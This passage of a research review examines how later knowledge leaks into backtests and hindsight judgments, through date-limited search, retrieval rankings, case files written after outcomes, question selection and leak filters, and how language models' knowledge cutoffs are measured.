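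Omissions can mislead a judge of ordinary decisions in the same way. If a complete list of a company's lawsuits up to 2025 includes none over a product launched in 2021, the judge learns that nobody sued over it and may be more lenient toward managers who skipped the safety review.

### What the leaks do to forecasts

El Lahib and colleagues also tested whether the leaks improve forecasts. They gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of the Google pages and had it answer 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training data ends. Each question had at least one page that scored 4.

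| Pages the model read | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Score 0, with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The paper's abstract gives the main comparison as 0.10 against 0.24, although 0.108 rounds to 0.11. The model did slightly better with the pages scored 3 and 4 together than with the 4s alone. El Lahib and colleagues think the extra pages helped the model confirm what it had read, but with 93 questions the difference could also be chance.

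The clean pages hardly helped. A developer who added date-limited search to a forecaster and saw its score improve on these questions would probably credit the search tool, even though nearly all of the improvement came from pages that revealed the answers.

But the drop from 0.242 to 0.108 does not measure how much leaks inflate a typical backtest. The researchers chose questions that had an answer page, and they showed the model the leaked pages without the 70 or so clean ones that would normally accompany them. They acknowledge that, because they used the same model to find the leaks and make the forecasts, both steps may share the same misreadings. The leak detector also had the correct answer, so it may have been more likely to flag pages that pointed towards that answer, even when they contained no later information. A forecaster who reads only such pages will do well whether or not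 they contain leaks.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) ran a test that avoids some of these problems. In September 2026 they began recording what four commercial search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were still open. Once the outcomes were known, they repeated the last searches made before the event for 60 of the questions, using each service's own date limit. One of the services, Parallel, had no limit that excludes later pages. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast from the results.

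| Search results | Results with later information, no date limit | The same, with date limit | Questions revealed, with date limit | Brier score, with date limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 42% | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 31% | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper (Google results) | 32% | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |

The recordings made before the event are a baseline that the Google and DuckDuckGo audit lacks. They cannot contain later information, yet the language model that checked for leaks flagged 3% of the recorded Tavily results and counted the answer as revealed for 10% of the questions. Some of these were plain errors, and in others the deciding fact was already public. These false alarms are too few to explain rates of 43% to 92%. The forecaster also read leaked and clean results together, as in an ordinary backtest. Leaks in the Tavily and Exa searches improved its Brier score a great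 deal compared with the 0.224 it got on the recorded Tavily results. The smaller improvement with Serper was not statistically significant.

The questions in this test closed within two weeks of opening, so a date limit can fail even when the decision is recent. But 44 of the 60 were about sport and culture, where websites often replace a match preview with a report of the result, so leaks may be less common for business or policy decisions.

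Missing dates cause many of these failures. Exa removed every result it dated after the limit, but it let through results with no date, which made up 61% of its results. A stricter rule that dropped all undated pages would discard most of what a decision-maker could have read, because only 36.8% of documents in the whole collection recorded by Tao and colleagues had a publication date.

Searching with a date limit can leak more later information than not searching. *TEMPO*, a 2026 study of backtests, measured how often a model used later information when ranking stocks. The rate was 5.4% when the prompt told the model to keep to a date, and 9.8% when the model retrieved documents through a strict date filter. *TEMPO* attributes the higher rate to financial news about later prices that got past the filter.

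Date limits are still useful as a first step. They more than halved the share of Tavily results that leaked later information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses Brave Search's date limit as the first of four safeguards, because without it the later checks would have to discard most of the results.

### Old pages in today's order

Even if every result is a genuine old page with no later text on it, the results can leak later knowledge, because today's search engine selects and ranks them.

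Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020. The first result had a wrong date, but the second was an article about how the Electoral College works. The date and the subject are obviously connected only because a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. When they searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous during the pandemic. They present such cases as strong hints, rather than proof, that later events affected the rankings. The institute existed in 2018, and without a stored list of that year's results, it is hard to say how high it would have ranked then.

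An invented example shows how much the order alone can reveal. Of the companies of a certain kind, 5% later collapse in an accounting scandal. For 80% of those companies, today's engine puts an old article about their accounts on the first page, because many people have since read it and linked to it. It does the same for only 10% of the others. The probability of a scandal, given such an article on the first page, is then

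(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

The judge's estimate could rise from 5% to 30% even if the judge reads nothing written after t. A judge who doesn't make this calculation may still blame the managers for ignoring an article that was hard to find at the time.

Date limits fail partly because of how modern search works. An *encoder*, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Because the encoder has learned facts from its training text, it may match a question with passages about the answer it associates with that question. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) demonstrates this bias in current systems. The paper is not about dates, but the bias matters for backtests. If an encoder was trained on reports of an election result,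 a search for the likely winner could favour old articles about the candidate who won.

Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, measured a leak of this kind. He trained encoders with yearly cutoffs from 2010 to 2024 on 412,248 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. Each encoder had to pick out an executive's real answer to an analyst's question from the other answers in the same call. The encoders ranked the right answer first for roughly 73% of questions. In one series, each encoder continued the training of the one before, and replacing the encoder available at the time with the 2024 one raised that share by 0.9 percentage points. Extra training on text already used in an encoder's training brought no gain, so the improvement came from the later text. In a second series, every encoder started from scratch with the same amount of training,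 and the later encoders had no net advantage.

The 0.9-point effect is small, but it comes from small encoders searching one kind of document. A web search engine can also use links and reading habits that built up after t, so the leak may be larger on Google.

#### Word matching and older encoders

Paleka and colleagues suggest using either a search method with no learned knowledge or an encoder from an earlier period, but warn that the results may be much worse. Both options require a collection of pages that the organiser can search with their own software, since Google does not offer its 2019 ranking.

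The first remedy is to match words. A common method, TF-IDF, adds up a weight for each word of the query:

weight = (times the word appears on the page) × log(N / n)

N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more. The formula contains no information about which institute in Wuhan matters. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) found that neural search models can learn a bias toward certain documents regardless of the query, and that word-matching methods have no such bias.

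Later knowledge can still affect search rankings through the counts of how many pages contain each word, because rarer words get more weight. If "virology" appears on 100 of a million pages, each appearance has a weight of 4, using base-10 logarithms. If a pandemic then raises the number to 10,000 in a million, the weight falls to 2. The organiser should therefore count only pages from before the decision time, t. Queries can also bring in later knowledge, even when the search matches exact words, if the person or model writing them has information from after t. For example, few people in 2019 would have searched for "jan 6" to learn about American politics.

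Word matching misses pages that express the same idea in different words. A test by Tao and colleagues gives a rough indication of how much this matters. Gemini's last forecasts scored 0.227 when it reread everything collected so far on a question, and 0.249 when it searched the same material with BM25, a refined form of TF-IDF. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test did not include an encoder-based search of the same material, so it doesn't show how much worse word matching is than encoder-based search.

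Older encoders may lose less accuracy than Paleka and colleagues feared. In Brini's first series, on earnings calls from 2025, the encoder trained on text up to 2010 ranked the right answer first 4 percentage points less often than the 2024 one, a loss of about a quarter of a point per year of age. Brini trained the 2010 encoder with current methods, and one actually built in 2010 would do far worse. His approach needs a large body of reliably dated text, which earnings calls provide and ordinary web pages often do not.

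El Lahib and colleagues did not test these remedies or archived pages. Recording search results while a question is open, as Tao and colleagues did, preserves both the text and the order of the results, but this is no longer possible for a past decision. In that case, word matching over a dated collection is probably the safest choice. The organiser can partly make up for its weaker ranking by giving the judge more of the results to read.

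## Case files written after the outcome, and filters for what leaks

Many decisions leave few dated records, and the fullest account is one written afterwards. A doctor writes the discharge summary when the patient leaves hospital, a tribunal sets out the facts of a dispute in the same document as its ruling, and a company reviews a project after it has failed. These authors know the outcome when they choose what to include. An organiser can delete the sentence that states the outcome, but the remaining facts may still point to it.

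*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) gives an invented example of a 68-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department. The notes from her arrival list weakness, a fast pulse, low blood pressure, no pain, and a history of high blood pressure and osteoarthritis. A summary based on her discharge papers might instead describe two days of black, tarry stools, light-headedness on standing, and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. The summary names no diagnosis, but the stools and the ibuprofen suggest bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A reader can't tell from the summary alone whether she mentioned both when she arrived, or whether whoever wrote the summary picked them out of a longer record because they explained the bleeding.

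The choice of facts in a case file can give away much of the answer, even when every fact is true. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) had the language model GPT-5.5 diagnose 181 cases in two ways. Working forwards, the model requested one piece of information at a time without knowing what it would find. Working backwards, it read the complete case except the official diagnosis and picked the most useful facts. A fresh session of the model then made a diagnosis from those facts alone.

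| Requests made or facts picked | Correct, working forwards | Correct, working backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 12 | 52.5% | 77.3% |

A single fact picked with the whole case in view led to the right diagnosis more often than twelve requests made without seeing the whole case. Some requests returned nothing new, so three requests produced only 2.09 facts on average. But when Ling cut the backward selection, made with the whole case in view, to the same number of facts in each case, it still gave 63.0% correct diagnoses, against 33.1% for the three requests. The main results cover only cases that the model could solve with complete information, so it probably had a good idea of the diagnosis when it picked the facts, much as someone writing a discharge summary does.

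### An audit of emergency admissions

Zhu and colleagues designed an audit, HindAudit, to measure this kind of hindsight in tests of diagnostic *agents*, language models that read a short case, order examinations and then name a diagnosis. Developers usually have another language model write the case from a discharge summary. If an agent orders an examination that nobody performed, a *simulator*, usually also a language model, makes up a result, often with the final diagnosis in its prompt. HindAudit therefore covers three ways later knowledge can enter the test: the diagnosis given to the simulator, the rest of the finished record given to the simulator, and the case text given to the agent.

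The audit uses 27,489 emergency admissions, in 50 common groups of diagnoses, from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from one American hospital. Zhu and colleagues prepared four versions of each case for 1,053 patients to measure the effect of the case text. One was a reconstruction based on the *triage* record, the notes staff make on a patient's arrival to decide how urgently the patient needs care. Four language models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and Microsoft's Phi-4, ranked the 50 groups using one version at a time.

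| Version of the case | Correct first choice | The same, with diagnosis names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint only | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Reconstruction: triage record, allergies, past illnesses, family history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary of the kind used in benchmarks | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

The summaries gave away this much despite two precautions. The model that wrote them had instructions to use only information from before the patient reached hospital and not to imply a diagnosis. A filter then rejected any summary that named the diagnosis. It removed 34.6% of the summaries, but 46.9% of the rest still contained a diagnosis word. The instructions and the filter came from DiagGym, an existing training environment for diagnostic agents.

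Deleting those words from every version lowered all the scores by 3 to 5 percentage points and left the gaps between the versions unchanged. The remaining clues were mostly descriptions of symptoms, such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding and "flatus" for a blocked bowel. Zhu and colleagues also trained a simple word-counting classifier. After they deleted diagnosis names and all words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and earlier history, it still got 49.9% right, compared with 35.8% from the main complaint alone. Replacing diagnosis names with a placeholder increased the leak, raising the classifier's accuracy from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because the placeholders showed how often and where the author had named the diagnosis.

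The format of the text explains little of the gap. When the same model rewrote the reconstructions as narratives, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. The wording of the prompt matters more. A different prompt, tried on one model, reduced the advantage over the reconstruction to 10.0 points for the summaries and 7.1 for the discharge histories.

#### Why the gap is an upper bound

An emergency doctor asks patients how their illness began, and the answers are part of the information set. The reconstruction lacks these answers because MIMIC-IV contains no notes that the emergency doctor wrote at the time. The discharge summary includes them, mixed with whatever its author later found relevant. Some of the 14-point gap for summaries and the 20-point gap for histories therefore comes from information the doctor had at the time. The data cannot show how much, so Zhu and colleagues call the gaps an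 upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

The summaries helped most with conditions that doctors usually confirm by a scan or a procedure. They raised accuracy by 48 points for intestinal obstruction and 34 for strokes caused by a blocked artery, but did not help with headache or nausea. This would make sense if scan results had influenced the people who wrote the summaries. But good questioning on arrival could also reveal an obstruction, and each group had only 10 to 31 patients.

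The upper bound is also only approximate, because the past illnesses in the reconstruction come from the discharge summary too, and any hindsight in them would make the gap too small. This effect is probably minor, since the reconstruction did hardly better than the sex and main complaint alone.

An organiser who wants an emergency doctor's first diagnosis graded thus has one file that may contain too much information and another that contains too little. The organiser could have the judge grade the diagnosis from each file. If the grades agree, the uncertainty about the file does not matter for that case. If they differ, the organiser should look for notes written on the day of the diagnosis before relying on either grade.

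Zhu and colleagues also let six agents order up to eight examinations, with real results from the record. The agents diagnosed 30.7% of cases correctly from the reconstruction, 37.9% from the summary and 43.2% from the discharge history. Their ranking barely changed, with only one pair swapping ranks between the reconstruction and the summary. A developer may therefore be able to use flawed cases to find the best of several quite different agents. But such cases can mislead a judge deciding whether one doctor was careless, because that decision depends on how hard the case was.

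#### The simulators

Developers have taken the most care with the simulators, but giving a simulator the diagnosis made little difference. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on real laboratory results, then used them to predict the diagnosis from simulated results. Adding the diagnosis to a simulator's prompt raised the classifiers' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The simulated results were less informative than real ones. General-purpose models given only instructions preserved 16 to 62% of the diagnostic signal, depending on the model and the classifier, and simulators trained for the task preserved 70 to 84%.

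A smaller analysis suggests some caution. In 175 cases of conditions usually diagnosed with blood and urine tests, one agent included the right diagnosis in its top five 8.0 percentage points more often with simulated results than with real ones. The simulator had both the finished record and the diagnosis, so this does not show which of them helped. The gap may arise because real patients sometimes have normal results where a textbook would predict abnormal ones. The simulator made 61% of such results abnormal when it had the full record and the diagnosis, compared with 39% when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint. The audit also covers only laboratory tests, and a simulated scan report written in words has more ways to reveal the diagnosis.

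#### Registered and exploratory results

Zhu and colleagues *registered* seven tests, meaning that they wrote down the hypothesis and the rule for success before each run. The first six failed. Five were about simulators, although the one of these that used an agent was inconclusive because the agent did about as well with no laboratory results. The sixth compared summaries with the main complaint and failed because of a badly chosen measure. It used the average probability that two different classifiers gave to the right diagnosis. The classifier that read the summaries was too cautious, so the measure showed no difference even though accuracy had risen by 13.4 points.

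The comparison with the triage reconstruction came afterwards and was exploratory. Researchers who keep looking after six failures can easily find something by chance, so Zhu and colleagues registered a seventh test on 1,091 other patients. To pass, both gaps had to be statistically significant and at least 5 points wide. The gap was 11.1 points for the summaries and 18.1 for the discharge histories. This is good evidence that the gaps are real, at least in this hospital's records and with these models. The tests with deleted names, with the six agents and on the 175 laboratory cases remain exploratory.

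### Tribunal judgments

Legal researchers face the same problem, because courts publish judgments but rarely the documents the parties filed beforehand. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their models predicted whether the claimant won, lost, or got some other result, such as an order to submit more evidence. The models read a few words describing the claim and a short summary of the facts. Language models had extracted both from the judgments, and the prompt for the factual summaries was meant to exclude the outcome.

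Legal experts nevertheless found language that revealed the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, counting every claim that at least one of two readers marked. To find out how much such language helps predict the outcome, Watson and colleagues used a simple model based only on three-word phrases. They used DeepSeek, a language model, to flag phrases that seemed to give away the result, such as "claimant failed to", which came to 200 of the simple model's 5,000. They then trained and tested the simple model with and without the flagged phrases.

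| Phrases in training | Phrases in the test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged | Only the 200 flagged | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 | Without the 200 | 60.85 |
| Without the 200 | Without the 200 | 61.62 |

Macro-F1 averages separate accuracy scores for wins, losses and other results, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common result. Answering "lost" every time would score about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of results as the whole collection. Doctoral students in employment law who read the same short texts scored about 51, lower than the model that had only the 200 phrases.

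The last row of the table shows that removing the flagged phrases before training lowered performance by less than one point, so Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments still contain useful information after this filtering. But the other 4,800 phrases come from the same texts, which a judge wrote to justify a ruling, and they may leak the outcome in less obvious ways. Deleting the obvious words from the emergency cases also changed little, but Zhu and colleagues concluded from this that such filters do not work. A better test is to use only documents from before the ruling. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Medvedeva and others, in which predictions got worse when the models had only such documents. That drop is not conclusive evidence of leakage, since the earlier documents may also lack facts that the parties knew.

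The list of 200 phrases is doubtful. A law professor and a doctoral student independently classified a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the student on 67% and with the professor on only 53%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the usual name for a claim over unpaid wages, which a worker could write on the claim form. A model that has learned that such claims often succeed is using information from before the ruling, so the score of 56.07 probably overstates how much real giveaways help a model predict the ruling.

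### How the choice of cases gives away the answer

Even a file that contains no later information can leak, because its inclusion in the test may reveal the outcome. If someone can grade in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A question about whether something will happen before a deadline can resolve early with only one answer. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a dataset by Halawi and others, who selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. Anyone who knows about that selection can answer yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036.

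At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In PROPHET, a 2025 dataset of questions that had resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%.

Such questions also give honest forecasters worse scores. Suppose 100 questions written in 2023 are each about whether a different event will happen before 2036, and the best forecast for each is 40%. By the end of 2024, ten of the events have happened. A tester who collects resolved questions gets those ten and drops the other ninety. The honest forecaster's Brier score on each is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, while a forecaster who has noticed the pattern answers yes and scores 0. If these questions make up a tenth of a test and both forecasters score 0.21 on the rest, the honest one averages 0.225 and the other 0.189.

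Paleka and colleagues therefore propose that testers use only questions for which every possible answer could be checked at the time of evaluation. In 2025 this rule excluded the question about the Queen, but a tester can use that question now, because her hundredth birthday would have fallen in April 2026. A tester could also move a distant deadline to a date that has already passed, for example by asking about civil war in Sudan before 2025. But the tester has to make the same change to the questions that are still open, or every remaining answer will again be yes.

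If somebody in 2026 collects five-year business plans from 2023 whose results are known, most will be plans that failed early, because the others are still running. A judge who realises this can mark every plan down and look perceptive. Drawing cases from complaints or lawsuits causes the same problem, since a malpractice file usually exists because a patient was harmed. The organiser can avoid this by choosing cases with a rule that uses only information from decision time, such as taking every operation in a certain week, and by waiting until all of them have had time to turn out well or badly.

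#### Questions written from later news

Some developers have language models write questions about the past from later news articles. News mostly covers things that happened, so the answer is too often yes. In a dataset published by Dai and others in 2025, Paleka and colleagues found a question on whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Without the article, nobody would have thought to ask this, and a sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific, though they call that judgment subjective.

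To look for such shortcuts, they took a small language model from 2021, too old to know about the events, and trained it on questions of this kind without giving it any documents. They report over 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions in their main text, but their appendix gives the result as up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the same method reached only 55% and 59%, where guessing would get 50%.

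Events can also keep questions from being written. If a company closes in early 2025, few journalists will write about its third-quarter revenue, so no article prompts a question about it. The question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the right answer would have been zero. Some developers add altered versions of their questions that have the opposite answer. This balances the yeses and noes, but the questions remain oddly specific.

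Marking schemes can also leak the outcome. Suppose somebody in 2026 writes a scheme for the January 2020 plan to open a chain of restaurants, and includes a point for having enough cash to survive six months without customers. Few people would have listed that in January 2020, and the judge can infer from it what went wrong. Criteria from the time, such as a bank's 2019 lending checklist, are safer.

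### Filters and their errors

Organisers often try to repair a file by screening it. The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words, such as the name of the diagnosis or "claim dismissed". It is easy to run and inspect, but it misses details that contain none of the listed words, such as the black stools. A language model can instead read each page and decide whether it contains later knowledge, but the result depends heavily on what the model is told to look for. DiagGym's filter checks only whether the summary directly contains the diagnosis.

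*OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful method. Its 611 cancer cases come from recorded *tumour boards*, meetings where specialists decide together how to treat a patient. A language model first reads the board's conclusion to identify the decision under review. It then checks whether anyone could have known each statement in the file when the board made that decision. If the board was deciding whether to operate, the model deletes what the surgeons later found. It deletes "finasteride was initiated" if the board was still deciding whether to start that drug, but keeps the statement if the patient was already taking it. The model keeps any statement it cannot date.

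The model may only delete text. In an earlier version without this restriction, it tended to rewrite whole sections. When a deletion leaves a section empty, the model deletes the heading too, because a note such as "no follow-up scans" would add a claim that was not in the record. In a second reading, a language model checks every edit and a random sample of the untouched text. Most of the faults it caught were facts removed from one question but left in another about the same patient, or deletions that made a phrase such as "the drug" refer to a different drug. Language models made all of these judgments, and similar models may well miss the same leaks.

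This test is better than a search for names, but it would still leave in the black stools, since the patient could have reported them on arrival. A filter that checks statements one at a time cannot detect a biased selection of facts, because each statement is acceptable by itself. Filling in the same form for every case, with fields chosen in advance, helps, as in the triage reconstruction. Another option is to have someone who does not know the outcome choose the facts from the full record up to decision time.

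#### Missed leaks

A filter has to catch every leaking page in a case file, because a single one can reveal the outcome. If it catches each leaking page with probability c and its errors are independent, it catches all k of them with probability cᵏ. If a file has five leaking pages, a filter that catches 90% of such pages will catch all five only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

| Leaking pages in the file | Filter catches 90% of pages | Filter catches 99% of pages |
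|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

Five is realistic, since the questions in the Google forecasting test had an average of 4.8 pages with the answer or a strong hint. The filter's errors are probably not independent, though. If all five pages report the outcome in similar words, the filter will tend to catch all of them or none, and the chance of catching all five could be anywhere between 59% and 90%.

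An organiser can estimate what share of leaks a filter catches by adding known leaks to clean files and counting how many it removes. The added leaks should include indirect hints as well as plain statements of the outcome, or the estimate will be too high.

#### A changed mix of evidence

Filters can distort a file even when they catch every leak. Paleka and colleagues point out that a page with a late update may originally have pointed towards the wrong answer. A forecaster at the time would have read the original version and might have been misled. If the filter drops the whole page, the backtested forecaster never sees the misleading evidence and looks better than it is.

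Suppose that ten writers publish articles in May about a planned merger. Six expect it to succeed and four expect it to fail. The merger collapses in August. The publishers add a line about the collapse to four of the optimistic articles and one of the pessimistic ones, and the filter correctly removes all five. A judge who reviews a decision from June now reads two optimistic articles and three pessimistic ones, so it will seem that most observers expected the merger to fail.

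False alarms also change what evidence remains. If five of 100 pages contain leaks, a filter that catches 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 10% of the clean pages will remove, on average, 4.5 leaking pages and 9.5 clean ones. A filter with access to the outcome may also flag an accurate prediction as later knowledge. It could delete an analyst's warning from May that the merger would collapse, and the judge would then excuse managers who had read the warning and ignored it.

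A stored copy from before decision time is again the best fix, because it keeps the original evidence. If no copy exists, deleting only the later sentences usually does less damage than dropping the page, as long as the publisher added to the old text rather than rewriting it. Checking the claims in the judge's written reasons may catch some leaks that get past the filter, but it cannot restore evidence the filter removed.

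## How to find out where a model's knowledge ends

Removing later information from a case file does not help if the language model judging the case was trained on text that gives the outcome. Developers rarely publish their training text, so an organiser has to rely on one of four dates to estimate where a model's knowledge ends. The *reported cutoff* comes from the developer. The *self-reported cutoff* is the date the model gives when asked. The *effective cutoff* is the date after which tests no longer find reliable knowledge. The *release date* is the day the developer made that version available.

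For gpt-oss-120b, the OpenAI model that scored pages in the audit of Google and DuckDuckGo, these dates span almost four years.

| Date | gpt-oss-120b | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported cutoff | September 2021 | Very little |
| Effective cutoff | September 2023 | The model reliably knows the tested subjects up to about then |
| Reported cutoff | June 2024 | Roughly how far the training text runs, if the developer is right |
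| Release date | 5 August 2025 | The released weights contain nothing later |

The first two dates come from *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), which tested 35 models. It gives the reported cutoff as July 2024, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June 2024, and OpenAI's developer page, *gpt-oss-120b*, gives 1 June 2024. Research papers often copy such dates with small errors, so it is best to take them from the developer.

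Even the correct reported cutoff is a weak guarantee that a model knows nothing later. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users when answers may become unreliable, not to help testers separate known events from unknown ones. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff, while Anthropic publishes two. According to *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge up to February 2025 and training data up to July 2025, which is the date an organiser needs to guard against leaks.

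The cutoff a model gives when asked is even less useful, because a model cannot inspect its training data. Pęzik and colleagues list reported cutoffs for 23 models, and 17 of these models gave an earlier date while none gave a later one. The model gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, which is the reported cutoff of OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5. It may be repeating what it learned from text about GPT-3.5, though nobody has tested this explanation.

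### Comparing versions of the same document

In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the distinction between reported and effective cutoffs. They took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured which month's versions a model predicted best.

Their measure was *perplexity*. A model reads a text one fragment at a time and gives a probability to each next fragment. If P(wᵢ) is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, the perplexity of a text with n fragments is

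exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ ln P(wᵢ))

A model that gave every fragment a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options each time. Text that resembles the training data usually has a lower perplexity. Cheng and colleagues averaged the perplexities for each month, leaving out the most extreme 5%, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

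For three models trained on a public collection called the Pile, the lowest point was March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. For RedPajama, it was the middle of 2019, even though its developers had included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two reasons for such gaps. First, much of the text comes from Common Crawl, and a 2023 crawl still contains many old pages, including copies of old Wikipedia articles on other websites. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from versions before 2023. Second, the programs developers use to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The Pile did not have this problem because its developers included their chosen Wikipedia copy three times, which outweighed the older versions. When a later edition removed those repeats,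 the lowest point moved to an earlier date.

The cutoff therefore differs between sources. Newspaper articles rarely have dozens of versions, and the perplexity of the Pile models on *New York Times* articles rose in early 2020, when the Pile's last crawl ended. A judge's knowledge of company accounts might likewise end earlier than its knowledge of the news.

The method has a serious weakness for detecting leaks, because the lowest point shows which version the model fits best, not the latest one in its training data. Suppose an organiser took mid-2019 as the end of RedPajama's knowledge and had it grade the January 2020 plan to open a chain of restaurants. The judge's training data would include a copy of Wikipedia made three years into the pandemic, so its grade could reflect later knowledge.

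The method also needs the probabilities the model gives to a text. These are easy to get for open models, but developers of closed models often withhold them, so testers usually have to ask those models questions instead. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied the probability-based method to five more models using the original code.

### Asking about dated news

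Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. By hand, they chose 1,713 questions whose answers were hard to predict before the news came out, about seven for each week. One question was who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They told each model they tested to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions.

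To find the date at which the grades fall, they used an algorithm called PELT, which divides the answers, in order of date, into stretches with different averages. In its usual form for this task, it looks for the division with the lowest value of

Σ (grade − average of its stretch)² + penalty × number of breaks

Suppose a model's grades over eight weeks are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. Without a break, the average is 1 and the squared differences from it add up to 6. With a break after week four, the averages are 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared differences add up to 1.5. The break lowers the sum by 4.5, so the algorithm keeps it if the penalty for adding a break is less than 4.5. The penalty stops the algorithm from adding a break at every random fluctuation.

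For gpt-oss-120b, the algorithm found a single break in September 2023. The average grade fell from 0.72 before the break to 0.19 after it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), forecasts by GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also got suddenly worse, as measured by Brier score, at each model's own cutoff. Because those cutoffs are four months apart, harder later questions are unlikely to explain both changes.

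The grades after the break are hard to interpret. An average of 0.19 might mean that gpt-oss-120b remembers a few later events, but guessing could also produce it. Another model averaged about 0.27 on 252 questions about events after its cutoff, which Pęzik and colleagues attribute to lucky guesses and grading mistakes. On the question of when George Foreman died, for example, the grader might give a high mark to the answer that he was still alive. A small amount of real knowledge would produce similar grades.

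Refusals cause the opposite problem. Developers train many models to decline questions about events after a stated date, so a test that counts refusals as ignorance will measure that training rather than what the model knows. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions about events after its last break. Pęzik and colleagues record refusals separately, which shows where this may have happened, but not what the model would have answered. Refusals explain less of the drop for gpt-oss-120b, which declined only 32% of the later questions.

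The measured date also depends on how much of its training data a model can retain. Google reports an August 2024 cutoff for two sizes of its Gemma 3 model, but the last break was in May 2024 for the larger and in January 2024 for the smaller. The smaller model was probably trained on text from the spring of 2024 without retaining enough of it to answer questions.

Many models have more than one break. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before its reported cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer first trained the model on text up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer text. However, at least 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a break in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many developers stopped collecting text in the same month. Harder questions from that month on,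 or less web text about later events, would explain the shared date better.

### Sampling recall month by month

Jia, who built the monthly files of American economic data, measured cutoffs on the same task he used to test for hindsight. He gave each model only a date and asked which way the market then moved. He asked 20 times for each month, with the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are, set to 1. The recall rate for a month is the share of the 20 answers that claim to recall how the market moved, whether or not they are right. The effective cutoff is the last month with a recall rate above 0.1, or at least three of the 20 answers.

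A model that always guesses would never reach a cutoff on this definition. Jia therefore reported a cutoff only if the direction a model named most was correct more often than chance in the months before the cutoff. Three small Llama models failed this test, with 43%, 48% and 50% correct, and the largest Llama model passed with 68%.

Twelve of the 15 models passed the gate, with cutoffs ranging from December 2023 to October 2025. A tester who compares all twelve on events from the spring of 2025 would therefore be testing only some of them on events after their cutoffs. Seven of the twelve have official cutoffs. For the two Claude models, the table uses Anthropic's date for reliable knowledge.

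| Model | Measured cutoff | Reported cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2024 | January 2025 | 8 months earlier |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2024 | January 2025 | 7 months earlier |
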